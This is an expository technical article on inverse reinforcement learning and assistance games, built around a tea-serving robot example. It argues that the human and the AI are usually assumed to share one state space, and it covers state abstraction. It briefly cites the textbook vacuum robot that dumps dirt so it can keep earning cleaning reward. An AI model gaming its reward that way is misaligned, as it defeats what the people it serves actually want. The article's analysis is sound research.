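# The shared state space in inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

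## How inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games are set up

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. For example, a program observes a driver keeping a safe distance, staying off the kerb and drifting back to the middle lane. From this it must infer a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is. In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside the person and has to learn their goal while helping them.

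Researchers study inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games because goals are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. If people cannot state their goals reliably, a machine might do better to infer them. To do that, it needs a description of the world that can represent both behaviour and goals. Nearly all of this work uses a list of possible situations, or states, and usually the same list for the person and the machine.

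### Markov decision processes

The standard description is the Markov decision process (MDP). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six items:

- S, the set of states;
- A, the set of actions;
- T, the dynamics, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay;
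- D, the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- R, the reward function, which gives a number to each state or, in some versions, to each state and action.

The word "Markov" refers to dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

Suppose a robot serves tea. Its state consists of the drink's temperature (20, 40, 60 or 80 °C) and the cup's location (counter or table), which makes eight possible states. A drink that nobody touches cools by 20 degrees a minute until it reaches 20 °C. The woman the robot serves instead thinks of the drink as "hot" at 60 °C or more and the cup as "clean" if somebody has washed it since its last use. Her reward for a hot drink on the table is 10 if the cup is clean and −5 if it is dirty. Washing the cup has a reward of −1, and everything else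 has a reward of 0.

A policy is a rule for acting, which assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The value of a policy in a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from following it:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

A companion quantity covers a single choice. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

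Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q. Suppose the woman has tea at 80 °C and a dirty cup. Ignoring discounting, serving at once gives her −5, doing nothing gives 0, and washing first gives 10 − 1 = 9. Washing first is optimal as long as it delays the tea by no more than a minute, because the tea still counts as hot at 60 °C.

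### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by starting from a policy and looking for the reward. When Russell posed the problem in 1998, he said the observer needs measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir restate the problem for an MDP, where the observer needs only the policy and the dynamics. The observer no longer needs separate measurements of the sensory inputs because the agent's policy is a function of the state, and the observer sees that same state.

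Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Lecture slides by Songhwai Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the argument. Let R depend on the state alone, and name the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the expert does, so action 1 is the best choice exactly when it leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that a leads to: P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The value V is itself a function of the reward, V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Put the two together and the condition reads

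(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Every term in this condition except R comes from the dynamics and the observed policy, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities that R must satisfy. The reward R = 0 satisfies them all, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue. Their heuristic is to choose, from the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. A linear programme can find such a reward.

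Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For driving, one feature might record whether the car has collided and another whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights set how much each matters. The value of a policy is then w·μ, where μ is the policy's average discounted total of each feature. A policy whose totals nearly match the expert's does nearly as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, given a bound on their size, so the learner doesn't need to recover those weights.

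Their algorithm uses this. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng note that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward. They add that the "true" reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is hard in practice to write as a function of the problem's states.

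Real people make mistakes, and a single mistake can rule out the true reward if the observer insists on optimal behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the strict condition with a probability. Better actions are more likely, but none is impossible:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α·Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(α·Q(s, b; R)), summed over all available actions b.

Here Q assumes the best possible play after the first action. The number α is the observer's confidence that the person chooses well. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. This is the IRL likelihood, sometimes called the Boltzmann model of choice. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any actions, and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observed action. Rescaling gives the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. An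 AI acting on the posterior can plan for the average reward under it, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that the resulting policy has the smallest expected loss.

The tea robot can run this calculation on its own states. In this example, the cup is always clean, α is 0.2, and the robot considers two possible rewards. The first gives 10 for a drink on the table at 60 °C or more, and the second gives 10 for any drink on the table. Each time the woman sees a drink, she either carries it to the table or abandons it. She carries over a drink at 80 °C, which has a probability of 0.88 under both rewards, so the robot learns nothing about which is right. Then she abandons a drink at 40 °C. This has a probability of 0.5 under the first reward, because she gains nothing from either choice, and 0.12 under the second, because she gives up 10. If the robot began at even odds, it now assigns a probability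 of 81 per cent to the first reward.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to scoring actions one at a time. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch. The action formula splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the lone route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues instead give each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so each route gets a third. They tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. On held-out trips, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, slightly above the 77.3 per cent for the action formula and the 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicts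 the fastest road. A successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles chance better by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time.

### The same behaviour fits many rewards

Assigning probabilities to rewards spreads belief over all those that fit the behaviour, which is more honest than picking one, but it does not remove Ng and Russell's degeneracy. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to three of them, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour. The same problem arises with the woman and her tea. If the only drinks available to her are at 80 °C, watching her bring a hundred of them will not change the robot's odds between "hot" and "any temperature".

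More observation of the same kind therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity, but observation of a different kind can. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents who choose noisily in roughly the way described above. They work out which rewards produce a given policy, and show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The 40 °C drink was a small example of such evidence. Without it, the ambiguity does no harm while the robot only repeats what it saw, but it matters when the robot has to decide whether to serve a cold drink.

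### Assistance games

A robot that learns from watching someone that they want coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that IRL leaves out the robot's objective, which has to be to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The robot should infer the reward to help it do so.

The idea has a predecessor in robotics and planning. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant sees a person's actions but not her goal and must choose how to help. They showed that the best choice is PSPACE-complete to compute, which in practice means out of reach for large problems, even when no chance enters the dynamics. Their person is part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made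 her a player. Their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, now usually called an assistance game, is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_AI}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, A_H and A_AI are the sets of actions available to the human and the AI, and T gives the probability of the next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ specifies what the human cares about through the reward R(s, a_H, a_AI; θ). P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, and γ is the discount factor.

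The initial state and θ are drawn at random from P₀, which both the human and the AI know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the current state, both act, and each sees the other's action. They receive the same reward, but the AI's policy can use only the history of states and actions, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards. It has to learn θ from what the human does. It has an incentive to learn because the reward depends on θ, and a better estimate helps it get more reward. The human benefits from teaching it for the same reason.

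Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the AI's belief, its probabilities over θ. They also show by example that a person who acts alongside a learner should not always do what would be best alone. In the example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ = 0.49. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot saw two staples, it would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while if it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, which gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Standard IRL would give the wrong estimate of her values, because it assumes that she chose the action that was best for its own sake.

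The optimal pair is an idealisation because it assumes that human and robot settle their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in reality. Later work often fixes a model of the human and looks for the AI's best response. Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that this turns the game into a decision problem for one agent with hidden information. Their general definition of assistance games also allows each side to see only part of the state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe the same history and build on that definition in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

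For years, the solved examples of assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to house-building in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Its assistant plans by searching ahead, using a neural network to predict rewards and human actions. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's block placements and removals from 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from about 71 to 80 per cent. The parameter θ and the main part of the state are both grids of blocks, so the assistant can compare the goal with the world block by block.

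The tea example can also be an assistance game. The woman and the robot can each wash the cup, carry it or wait, and θ holds her three numbers, 10, −5 and 1, which the robot does not know. She can teach the robot by washing a dirty cup in front of it. But the reward is defined on the states in S, and if S is the robot's list of eight, which does not record whether the cup is clean, no θ can make a dirty cup worth less than a clean one.

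## What it means to assume one shared state space

The tea robot fails because it uses one list of eight states to express what the woman wants, to describe how she plans, and to do its own planning. The shared-state assumption is that one list can serve all three purposes. If S_H is the set of situations the human distinguishes and S_A is the AI's set, the assumption treats them as the same set S. The assumption is easy to miss because it is usually made through the notation, which has only one letter for states.

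### The parts of the assumption

The assumption has five parts, and a model can include some without the others. The table shows where each part enters the IRL likelihood and the assistance-game tuple.

| Part | In the IRL likelihood P(a \| s, R) | In the assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Same states | The person responds to the same s that the observer records | One set S serves both players |
| Same dynamics | Q(s, a) looks ahead with the observer's T | One T predicts what follows for both |
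| Same features | R(s) = w·φ(s) uses the observer's φ | θ can only weigh properties of states in S |
| Same observations | Her choice depends on s itself, not on a signal about s | Both players see the current state before acting |
| Markovian reward | R takes only the present state | R takes only the present state and actions |

The dynamics are the least visible part of the assumption, because T appears inside Q. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, point out that an observer who scores a candidate reward typically computes the best policy for it using the task's true dynamics. The formula does not include the person's own beliefs about what her actions lead to.

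To see what the likelihood would look like without the assumption, it helps to separate the world from each party's view of it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, start with a world state s that neither party sees in full. The human receives observations o_H, such as what reaches her eyes, and reduces them to a representation φ_H(o_H), which retains what matters to her for the task. Her reward and her policy π_H both work on that representation. The robot has its own observations and its own map. For a single moment, these pieces give the probability of an action as

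P(a | s) = Σ P(o_H | s) · π_H(a | φ_H(o_H)), summed over her possible observations o_H.

The standard likelihood is the special case in which the human sees s itself, her representation keeps everything in the robot's description of s, and she plans with the robot's T. In other cases, a robot that uses the standard likelihood interprets her action as if she had chosen it using the robot's representation, and it can infer the wrong reward. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), the human and robot receive the same observations, and only their maps from observations to features differ.

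### Six kinds of mismatch

Six kinds of mismatch can follow, each of which a small case can illustrate:

- The human's states group the AI's. The woman counts tea at 60 °C and tea at 80 °C as the same thing, "hot", while the robot counts two states.
- The human's reward depends on history. She wants at most one coffee a day, and the robot's state records the cup in front of her but not the cups she has already drunk.
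- The AI lacks a feature. She cares whether the cup is clean, and the robot tracks only temperature and location.
- The dynamics differ. She believes that a saucer on top keeps tea hot for an hour, but in the robot's model the tea cools by 20 degrees a minute anyway.
- The observations differ. The robot reads a thermometer in the cup, and she sees the cup from across the room.
- A human variable has no counterpart. She wants the ghosts in her house to be happy, and the robot's model contains no ghosts, a case from the essay *The Pointers Problem*.

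Five parts give six kinds of mismatch because the states can differ in two ways. The human's list can be coarser than the AI's, or it can include something that the AI's list cannot represent. A single case can combine several kinds. For example, if "clean" means that somebody has washed the cup since its last use, the robot lacks both a feature and a piece of history.

### Recent assistance games still use one state space

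The number of possible goals in assistance games has grown greatly, but the state space is still shared. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the goal and the state use the same 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns 1, and each incorrect one loses 1. AssistanceZero's neural network predicts the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house, and the search uses those probabilities to estimate the reward of each move. The assistant built about 27 per cent of the house itself. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has to learn prediction and action together, it never built more than about 7 per cent.

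The human study kept the shared grid. Sixteen people built houses with different assistants, and the game could show them the target house as translucent blocks. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. No participant started with a vaguer goal, such as a cosy house, that the assistant would have had to translate into blocks.

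Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for chatbots. The state would be all the messages so far, θ would be a written description of a task, and a second language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This allows goals to be described in words, but the judge has access only to the conversation. If a user wants her tap to stop dripping, whether it still drips might never come up in the messages.

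Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the same tuple, with the human moving first in each round. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose she puts her block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot interprets this move by how often someone working alone would make it. A fully rational person would always make it if she wanted the squat shape, and half the time if she wanted the tall one, because either block could come first. If the robot started with probability b for the squat shape, its updated probability approaches 2b/(1 + b) as the human is assumed to be more rational. When b is below 1/3, this stays below a half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall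 shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Since she cannot get the squat shape whatever she does, Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes she works out how the ordinary robot, which sometimes makes mistakes, would respond to each of her moves. The side block is then her better move only if she wants the squat shape. In the limit where she chooses perfectly, the robot becomes certain that she wants the squat shape when it sees a side block. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning about each other is already optimal if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the human. Their numerical tests use the same two shapes.

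This remedy requires more shared knowledge than ordinary IRL does. To predict the robot's response, the person has to know its prior P₀, which means she also has to know the states and candidate goals the prior covers. Lazarski and Fisac follow earlier work in assuming that both players know P₀. They also count arrangements that differ only by sliding or turning as one state for both players, because their person doesn't care where the structure stands or which way it faces.

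This merging affects what the robot infers. The formula 2b/(1 + b) comes from counting one best move for the squat shape and two for the tall one. If the ordinary robot counted the four sides of the stack as separate moves, there would be four best moves for the squat shape and five for the tall one. The formula would become 5b/(4 + b), and the robot would build the wrong shape whenever b was below 4/9, rather than 1/3. Even in this small example, the inference depends on whether the human and robot agree about which moves are the same.

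*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the players share less. Its game has no world state and no common prior, though one set of preferences and one reward function still apply to both players. In each round the human sees a preference θ and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. The players start without a common language, so they have to learn from experience what her actions mean. The paper gives learning algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The assistant can learn without a common description of the world because it sees the reward after every round,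 whereas the robot's policy in the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cannot use the rewards.

Some frameworks give the two parties separate models. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish the true task, each party's model of that task, and each party's model of the other. They leave the form of these models open, so their framework can describe a mismatch but doesn't include a way to infer a reward when the models differ. Their survey also finds that researchers who build an AI to correct a person's model of a task implicitly assume that the AI already knows that model.

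### Irrational people and badly chosen rewards

People can also make mistakes within a state space they fully share with the AI. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players, all using the same block grid. They scored each by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people really did. On people building alone, two models that chose moves to maximise reward scored 12.23 and 6.85, while a model that imitated recorded play scored 1.89 and one that combined imitation with planning scored 1.98. These improvements came from changing the model of choice while the state space stayed fixed. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise dropped the requirement that the human be rational, but their method relies on her having full information.

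A state mismatch can make a rational person look irrational. Suppose half the cups are dirty, every drink is at 80 °C, and the woman abandons exactly the drinks in dirty cups. The robot cannot see dirt, so it sees her abandon half of the hot drinks. Suppose it then fits α, its confidence that she chooses well, to this behaviour. The best fit is 0, which would mean she chooses at random, although she has made no mistakes. With α at 0, every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the robot can learn nothing more from watching her.

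Choosing a bad reward function is a different problem from having inadequate states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Midas knew that food existed, and he could have made a better wish about the same world. If some reward function on the AI's states would rank outcomes as the person does, the designer chose the wrong function. If none would, the designer has to change the states.

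The vacuum robot that dumps dirt to clean it up again could be either kind of case. If its state records how much dirt is on the floor, a designer can fix the problem by rewarding a clean floor instead of each act of cleaning. Bobu and colleagues treat the example as a failure of representation, because their robot's reward depends only on the amount of dust it collects, not on whether it adds dust to the floor or covers the whole house. A reward based on that amount alone cannot distinguish a clean house from a floor that the robot keeps dirtying.

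### Could the state be the whole physical world?

One natural defence of assuming a shared state space is to let S be the complete physical state of the world, down to the last atom. Hot tea and clean cups are part of the physical world, so some function on S should give each physical state the reward that the woman would give it. But the robot can learn that function from her behaviour only if the function is among its candidate rewards and she planned her actions over S.

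Such a function may not always exist. Two cups could in principle match atom for atom even though somebody washed one and a dog licked the other clean, and she wants the washed one. A defender can reply that the rest of the world retains traces of what happened, or can add the history to the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) adds the history for goals such as "never enter the room". No set of ordinary states expresses that goal, but some set does once each state records the path that led to it. Other concepts are harder to define on states. She may have no settled view on whether a one-second rinse counts as washing, whereas a function on S has to give an answer for every cup. Her concepts may also refer to things that no physical state contains, such as happy ghosts. For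 many everyday goals, though, the defender can reasonably claim that a suitable function exists, at least approximately.

The robot still has to include that function among its candidates, because in Bayesian IRL a reward that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose the robot's physical state includes every trace of dirt, but its two candidate rewards are still 10 for a hot drink on the table and 10 for any drink on the table. This time the woman likes tea at any temperature and refuses dirty cups. When she abandons a 40 °C drink in a dirty cup, the robot, starting from even odds, assigns 81 per cent to "hot", as before. After three such drinks it assigns about 99 per cent. The robot is nearly certain that she wants her drinks hot, which is false, because neither candidate reward depends on the dirt in its state.

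The designer could allow every possible reward on S, but then there would be far too much to learn. Just 300 yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, and an unrestricted reward has a separate number for each. Bobu and colleagues make the same point about robots that learn directly from raw sensor readings. The readings may contain everything that matters, but learning a reward that holds up in new situations would take a massive amount of varied data from people. A short list of features needs less data, but they think it unrealistic to expect a designer to list in advance everything a person may care about. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) calls the choice of candidate goals critical for robots that share control with a person, since the robot has to find the person's true goal among them.

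Even if the candidate rewards include the right one, the likelihood assumes that the person planned using the physical state. Bobu and colleagues argue that such a state is neither fully observable nor useful in practice, and that people attend to what matters for their task and often ignore the rest. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realising that it is one. An observer who assumes she knows it is a bike lane could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

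The same thing can happen with the tea. Suppose the robot is choosing between two rewards for a hot drink in a dirty cup, −5 if she minds dirt and 10 if she doesn't. She does mind, but the film of dirt on her cup is too thin to see, and she carries it to the table. With α at 0.2 as before, that action has a probability of 0.27 if she minds and 0.88 if she doesn't. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns 77 per cent to the reward under which she doesn't mind dirty cups. Adding physical detail to S makes this error more likely, because the likelihood is calculated as if she knew every detail the robot records. The robot can use detailed states to plan its own actions, but to interpret her actions it needs the states she plans with and a rule that matches each of its own states to one of hers.

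## When several detailed states can be treated as one

A rule that matches each of the robot's states to one of the woman's is a state abstraction, a map that groups detailed states into fewer coarse ones. In the tea example, the rule groups drinks at 60 °C and 80 °C as "hot" and drinks at 20 °C and 40 °C as "not hot". Reinforcement learning researchers study such maps because planning with fewer states takes less computation. They have worked out when a plan made with the groups is still good in the detailed world, and so when the robot can safely plan with the woman's list instead of its own.

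### The coarse model and its weights

Write g(s) for the coarse state that contains the detailed state s. A planner that works on coarse states needs a reward and dynamics for them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build both by averaging. They give each detailed state a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, so that the weights within each group add up to 1. For a coarse state c and an action a,

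R_c(c, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over the states s in c;

T_c(c, a, c′) = Σ w(s) T(s, a, s′), summed over the states s in c and s′ in c′.

The weights set how much each detailed state counts towards its group. The definition allows any choice of weights, but the choice affects what the coarse model predicts about the tea. Suppose nobody touches a hot drink for a minute. A drink at 80 °C cools to 60 °C and is still hot, while one at 60 °C cools to 40 °C and is no longer hot. In the coarse model, the probability that the drink is still hot is therefore w(80), which is 0.5 with equal weights and 1 if all the weight is on 80 °C.

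Because the coarse model applies the same probability every minute, it gives a probability of w(80)² that a drink is still hot after two minutes. With equal weights that is 0.25, although no drink in the example stays hot for two minutes. A drink at 80 °C is still hot with probability 1 after one minute and 0 after two, and no value of w(80) produces both. The robot could set the weights by counting how often it observes each temperature, but those counts depend on how people behave. If the woman starts to brew her tea just before she sits down, more of the hot drinks will be at 80 °C, and the coarse dynamics will change even though tea cools the same way as before.

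A model that predicts wrongly can still lead to good decisions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. If the planner merges all the cells in one row, it can no longer predict exactly which cell the agent will reach next, because that depends on the agent's column, but moving forward is still the best action from every column.

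### Five kinds of grouping

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts previously proposed groupings of states into five kinds, according to what the states in a group must have in common. The table gives the conditions and guarantees as *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises them. Q-learning estimates Q from experience, without a model of the dynamics.

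| What the grouping preserves | Two states can share a group if | Is an optimal coarse policy optimal in the detailed model? | Does Q-learning on the groups lead to an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability | Yes | Yes |
| Values of all policies | each action has the same Q in both, whatever policy on the groups comes after it | Yes | Yes |
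| Optimal values | each action has the same Q in both when the best policy comes after it | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | the same action is best in both and worth the same | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle unless the learner's way of acting is fixed |
| Best action only | the same action is best in both | Not always | Not always |

Each condition in the table is looser than the one above it, so a grouping that meets one condition also meets all those below it. Looser conditions allow larger groups. Abel and colleagues use a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide, with the reward along the top edge. Every cell in a row has the same optimal values, so a planner can reduce the 40 states to 10 without losing anything.

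The woman's "hot" meets some of these conditions but not others. Suppose the cups are clean and γ is 0.9 per minute. Carrying a hot drink to the table at once gives a reward of 10 at both 80 °C and 60 °C. Waiting a minute first has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 at 80 °C and 0 at 60 °C. Because the value of waiting differs between the two temperatures, "hot" preserves neither the dynamics nor the optimal action values. It does preserve the best action, which is to carry the drink at once, and that action's value of 10. In the coarse model, waiting has a value of 9 × w(80), which is below 10 whatever the weights, so the robot correctly carries the drink straight away.

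The same argument works in general. If one action is best in every state of a group and is worth the same in each, its average over the group equals that value, whatever the weights. Any other action is worth at most that much in each state, so its average can't be higher. The best action in the detailed model therefore stays best in the coarse one.

When the cup is dirty, the two temperatures cannot be merged without loss. Suppose the robot can now see dirt, and that washing a cup takes a minute. At 80 °C, washing first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the robot's best option. At 60 °C, the tea goes cold during washing, so washing first is worth −1. Serving at once is worth −5, so doing nothing, which is worth 0, is best. The two temperatures need different actions, so "hot tea in a dirty cup" fails all five conditions. With equal weights, the coarse model values washing at −1 + 9 ×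 0.5 = 3.5, and the robot would wash the cup at both temperatures, which loses 1 at 60 °C. If w(80) were below 1/9, it would do nothing at both temperatures, which loses 8 at 80 °C. No choice of weights can fix this, because a plan on the groups has only one action for both temperatures.

### Why the same best action is not enough

States with the same best action can't always share a group, because the robot also has to choose which of those states to aim for. Suppose it can pour tea from an old pot with no penalty, or brew a fresh pot with a penalty of 1. The woman gets 10 from fresh tea and 2 from stale tea. Once the robot has poured either tea, the best action is to serve it, so the last condition in the table allows a single coarse state, "poured".

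Without discounting, and with weight w on fresh tea, the coarse model values a poured drink at 10w + 2(1 − w), whichever pot it came from. The old pot looks better by exactly 1 for every w, because the only remaining difference between the pots is the 1 unit of reward lost by brewing. The robot serves stale tea and gets a reward of 2, when it could have brewed fresh tea and got 9. The condition on the best action and its value would have kept the two drinks as separate states, because one is worth 10 and the other 2.

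*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* doesn't contradict this when it lists a loss of zero for groups that share only a best action, because that is the loss of the best policy the groups can express. They can express "brew, then serve", but the coarse model doesn't lead the planner to it. The dissertation points out that such a policy must exist before an algorithm can learn it, but that its existence doesn't guarantee success.

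Walsh and colleagues show the failure in a grid world whose state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving the optimal value of every action requires both positions and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the positions, because changing the colour is never the best action. Preserving just the best action requires only the horizontal position, but planning with that alone gives a suboptimal policy.

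### Testing the groups before the reward is known

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot does not yet know the reward, and three of the five conditions depend on what is optimal under it. A grouping can therefore meet those conditions under one candidate reward and fail them under another. The condition on rewards and dynamics is easier to check in advance. If every candidate gives all the detailed states in a group the same reward, the robot only has to check the dynamics, and one check covers every candidate.

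The looser conditions allow larger groups, but the robot would have to check them for each candidate reward. Walsh and colleagues address a similar problem, carrying a grouping from old tasks to new ones. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, finds which features each one needs, and keeps every feature that at least one task needs. A robot could do the same by treating each candidate reward as a task. Walsh and colleagues warn that the features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is rare. The method also takes a lot of computation, because finding groups based on optimal values means solving the sample tasks first. They accept this because the grouping then saves computation on later tasks.

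### Bisimulation and homomorphisms

The strictest kind of grouping is closely related to bisimulation, an idea from the theory of computation. Roughly, two states of a process are bisimilar if each transition from either state has a matching transition from the other that leads to a bisimilar state. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) extended this to MDPs, where the rewards must also match. Walsh and colleagues cite their version as an example of a grouping that preserves rewards and dynamics. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* reports that every grouping of the strictest kind is a bisimulation but that the reverse does not hold, so bisimulation can merge more states.

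An algorithm can find groups of states that preserve the dynamics. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call a division of the states homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. Their algorithm takes any division and finds the coarsest homogeneous one that can be made by only splitting its groups.

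The woman's two groups for the tea are hot (60 and 80 °C) and not hot (20 and 40 °C). If the robot waits a minute, tea at 80 °C stays hot but tea at 60 °C does not, so those two temperatures need separate groups. Tea at 20 or 40 °C stays in the group that is not hot, so those temperatures can remain together. With three groups (80 °C, 60 °C and not hot), the forecast is exact and no longer depends on the weights.

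Replacing four temperatures with three groups removes only one state, but grouping removes more when the robot's states are more detailed. Suppose the thermometer reads whole degrees from 20 to 100, giving 81 possible readings, and the tea still cools by 20 degrees a minute. The same procedure gives four groups: 100 °C, 80 to 99 °C, 60 to 79 °C, and everything below 60 °C. The first three differ in how many minutes the tea will stay hot. The robot does not need the exact temperature to plan for the woman, but it does need this number, which it can't work out from knowing only that the tea is hot.

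MDP homomorphisms, developed by Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto, go further by matching actions as well as states. In a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal through the goal are equally far from it, but moving east from one corresponds to moving north from the other. A grouping that compares east with east would keep the cells apart. A homomorphism uses one map for states and, for each state, another map for actions. The rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group must agree after both maps. *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* reports Ravindran's result that an optimal policy for the smaller model translates back into an optimal policy for the larger one. Lazarski and Fisac use a symmetry of this sort when they merge block stacks that differ only by a turn, since turning a stack also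 changes which side each move refers to.

### Groups that are only nearly alike

In a realistic model, two states may never match exactly. In one test by Abel and colleagues, a randomly generated task with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal values, so exact grouping saved nothing. They therefore allow states to share a group if, for every action, their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε. With all rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the best coarse policy, used in the detailed model, loses at most

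2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy, from any starting state. The proof has three steps:

1. The coarse model's Q-values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the detailed ones.
2. An action that looks best in the coarse model can therefore fall short of the truly best action by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), since the model may overrate one and underrate the other.
3. The planner can make an error of this size at every step, and adding up the discounted errors brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

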